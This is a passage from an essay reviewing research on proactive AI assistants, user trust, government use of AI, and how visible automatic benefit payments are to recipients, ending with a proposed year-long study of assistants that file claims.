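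Modern tools are far better at interpreting the work, but their timing still matters. Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, added unrequested suggestions about code quality to a commercial code editor, and 15 professional developers used it for five working days on their own projects. Developers opened 52% of the suggestions that offered a review just after they had saved a finished piece of work. They opened 31% of those that offered further help just after they had rejected an AI edit, and dismissed 62%. One developer compared the offers after a rejected edit to advertising.

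People in the middle of a task already know what they are trying to do, so the rejected edit was not necessarily a good moment to step in, even though the developer still had an unsolved problem. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) notes that programmers spend significant time rebuilding their train of thought after an interruption, which adds to errors and frustration.

Writers protect their concentration in the same way. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, Zhang, Davis and colleagues (2026) had 16 people spend a week using a text editor that let them create their own AI helpers and choose what each one would comment on and when. The participants often ignored these helpers to keep writing, despite having set them up themselves. They found the suggestions less intrusive when these were visually small and didn't tell them what to do.

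An agent can avoid interrupting its user by working while the user is away. In the study by Oh and colleagues, only 27% accepted correct help that competed with what the user was doing, but 98% accepted work done overnight, even if it needed correcting in the morning. Even when immediate help would take only ten minutes to review and wouldn't get in the way of anything, 64% preferred that it be done overnight. This is good support for preparing the tenant's claim at night and showing it at breakfast. It doesn't support filing the claim at night, because the user couldn't then correct it before anyone else saw it.

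### Using an agent and trusting it

In 2025, the Pew Research Center reported in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and that 62% said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. So at least 12% of adults, which is millions of people, and probably many more, use AI regularly even though they are more concerned than excited about it.

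People who worry about AI but keep using it may have good reasons. The tool may be useful enough to outweigh the worry, their employer may require it, or they may be worried about AI's effect on society rather than about their own assistant. It would be wrong to dismiss their worry because they keep using the product, or to predict from it that they will leave. A quarter of Muse's users open it daily, but that figure doesn't show how many of them think it is on their side.

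The developers in Kuo and colleagues' study gave mixed answers too. Two-thirds said the suggestions helped them finish tasks faster, but only 27% called them reliable and 47% felt comfortable accepting them. People were actively using the tool on 18 computers on the first day, but on only 8 by the fifth. Eight of the 18 participants chose to carry on after the study, which Kuo and colleagues take as a sign of lasting value. That is encouraging for a prototype, although more than half of the participants had stopped using it.

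People also accepted or copied unrequested suggestions faster, taking 45 seconds on average compared with 101 seconds for requested ones. Kuo and colleagues think the unrequested suggestions fitted the work better. Those suggestions may also have been simpler, or people may have checked them less carefully, which would be a problem in a claim for benefits. Jo and colleagues likewise warn that applicants might find an AI system less burdensome partly because they trust it too much. They suggest publishing evidence on how well such systems perform, since the people they interviewed often preferred AI or a human caseworker without clear evidence about either.

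Developers can learn more about trust from the limits people set than from satisfaction scores or daily use. Oh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who lets an agent edit test files freely, then starts requiring approval after several mistakes. The programmer still uses the agent and might not complain in a survey, but clearly trusts it less. With a personal assistant, a user would show the same loss of trust by disconnecting the bank account, lowering a spending limit or starting to open every draft.

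### When the government uses AI

People can switch off an assistant they distrust, but not the housing agency. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people in the UK react when officials hand work to AI. Their 1,198 participants each read three short descriptions, about taxes, welfare applications and bail decisions. Some described human officials doing the work, and others AI doing it with clear benefits. A third set added a paragraph about one risk: that the government would come to depend on AI, that people couldn't properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

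When people read only about the benefits of government use of AI, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71 on a seven-point scale, and their sense of losing control rose from 4.14 to about 4.5. When the description also named a risk, the sense of losing control rose to about 5.4 and trust fell below its level for human officials. After reading about dependence on AI, 82% felt a lack of control, compared with 45% of those who read about human officials.

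The trust score combined a question about whether the government acts in citizens' best interests with one about whether it makes quick and good decisions. A description of faster service might have improved only the answers to the second question, so the rise in the score doesn't show that AI made people think the government was more likely to act in their interests.

The comparison is also a little unfair to AI, because nobody read a paragraph about the faults of human officials. Many people can't see how a caseworker reached a decision either, and they might have felt just as powerless if reminded of this. None of the descriptions was about a government helping people who hadn't applied, and an unexpected payment may feel quite different from a bail decision.

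Still, an agency shouldn't expect good results to settle people's worries about control. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that support could fall as AI spreads and more people learn about its risks. It would be better to reduce those risks than to hide them, which would only delay the fall in support. For example, the agency could give every household a named person who can change a decision, and tell people about this in the same letter as the payment.

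### Money that nobody notices

If people receive a payment without having to do anything, they may not realise that the government is helping them. In 2009, the US government cut taxes for about 95% of working families by slightly reducing what employers took from each pay packet. Officials chose this method partly because they thought people would spend small, regular amounts rather than save them. The following year, fewer than one in ten people in a *New York Times*/CBS News poll knew that taxes had gone down for most Americans, and about a third thought their own had gone up.

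The political scientist Suzanne Mettler described this more generally in *The Submerged State* (2011). In a 2008 survey, she asked Americans whether they had ever used a government social program, then asked about specific ones. 60% of those who had deducted mortgage interest from their taxes had said they had never used such a program, as had 47% of people who had received the Earned Income Tax Credit and 44% of those on Social Security pensions, but only 25% of people who had used food stamps.

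People notice food stamps partly because getting them is hard work, so visibility alone doesn't build trust. For *Lessons of Welfare* (1999), the political scientist Joe Soss interviewed people on two American programs. Those on cash welfare depended heavily on individual caseworkers, often felt humiliated, and tended to conclude that government in general wouldn't listen to them. People on disability insurance, who had less of this contact, thought better of government. If claiming a benefit is unpleasant, paying it automatically could protect trust by sparing people the experience, even if they never feel grateful.

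Visible payments can also win support. *Government Transfers and Political Support* (Manacorda, Miguel and Vigorito, 2011) compared poor households in Uruguay that just qualified for a new monthly payment with others that just missed it. Those who received it were 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to prefer the current government to the previous one. But supporting the politicians in power isn't the same as believing that public agencies are competent or fair.

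An agency can pay a family automatically and still make the payment visible by writing to them, as Austria does with its family allowance. The letter should name the program and explain why the family qualifies. The agency shouldn't use it to campaign, as many people thought the US Treasury did when it printed President Trump's name on stimulus cheques in 2020.

A personal assistant could hide the government's part even more. If it tells the tenant "I found you $300 a month", the tenant may thank the company that made the assistant. Mettler found something similar with student loans, where students dealt with banks although the government guaranteed the money. The tenant might trust the assistant more without trusting the government more, even though taxpayers provided all the money. The assistant should say that the housing agency pays the benefit and that the tenant was already entitled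 to it. This also helps if something goes wrong, because the tenant needs to know who made the decision.

### The studies that are missing

Most of these experiments recorded what people felt after reading a short description. Participants who used a working tool did so for hours or days, and the worst likely outcome was a spoiled file or an annoying interruption. None of the studies followed people for a year while an agent handled their money, or measured how trust changes when someone gets a benefit without asking and later has to repay it. Robodebt and MiDAS suggest that the damage to trust could be severe, but those systems accused people instead of helping them.

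A useful study would recruit people who agree to let an assistant handle their benefits or bills for a year, and randomly give them one of three versions. One would ask before every filing, another would prepare the filing for a single confirmation, and the third would announce each filing and wait several days for an objection. The researchers would ask participants separately about the assistant's competence, its loyalty and their own sense of control, and count how often people withdrew permissions or caught real mistakes. They should also keep interviewing anyone who quits.
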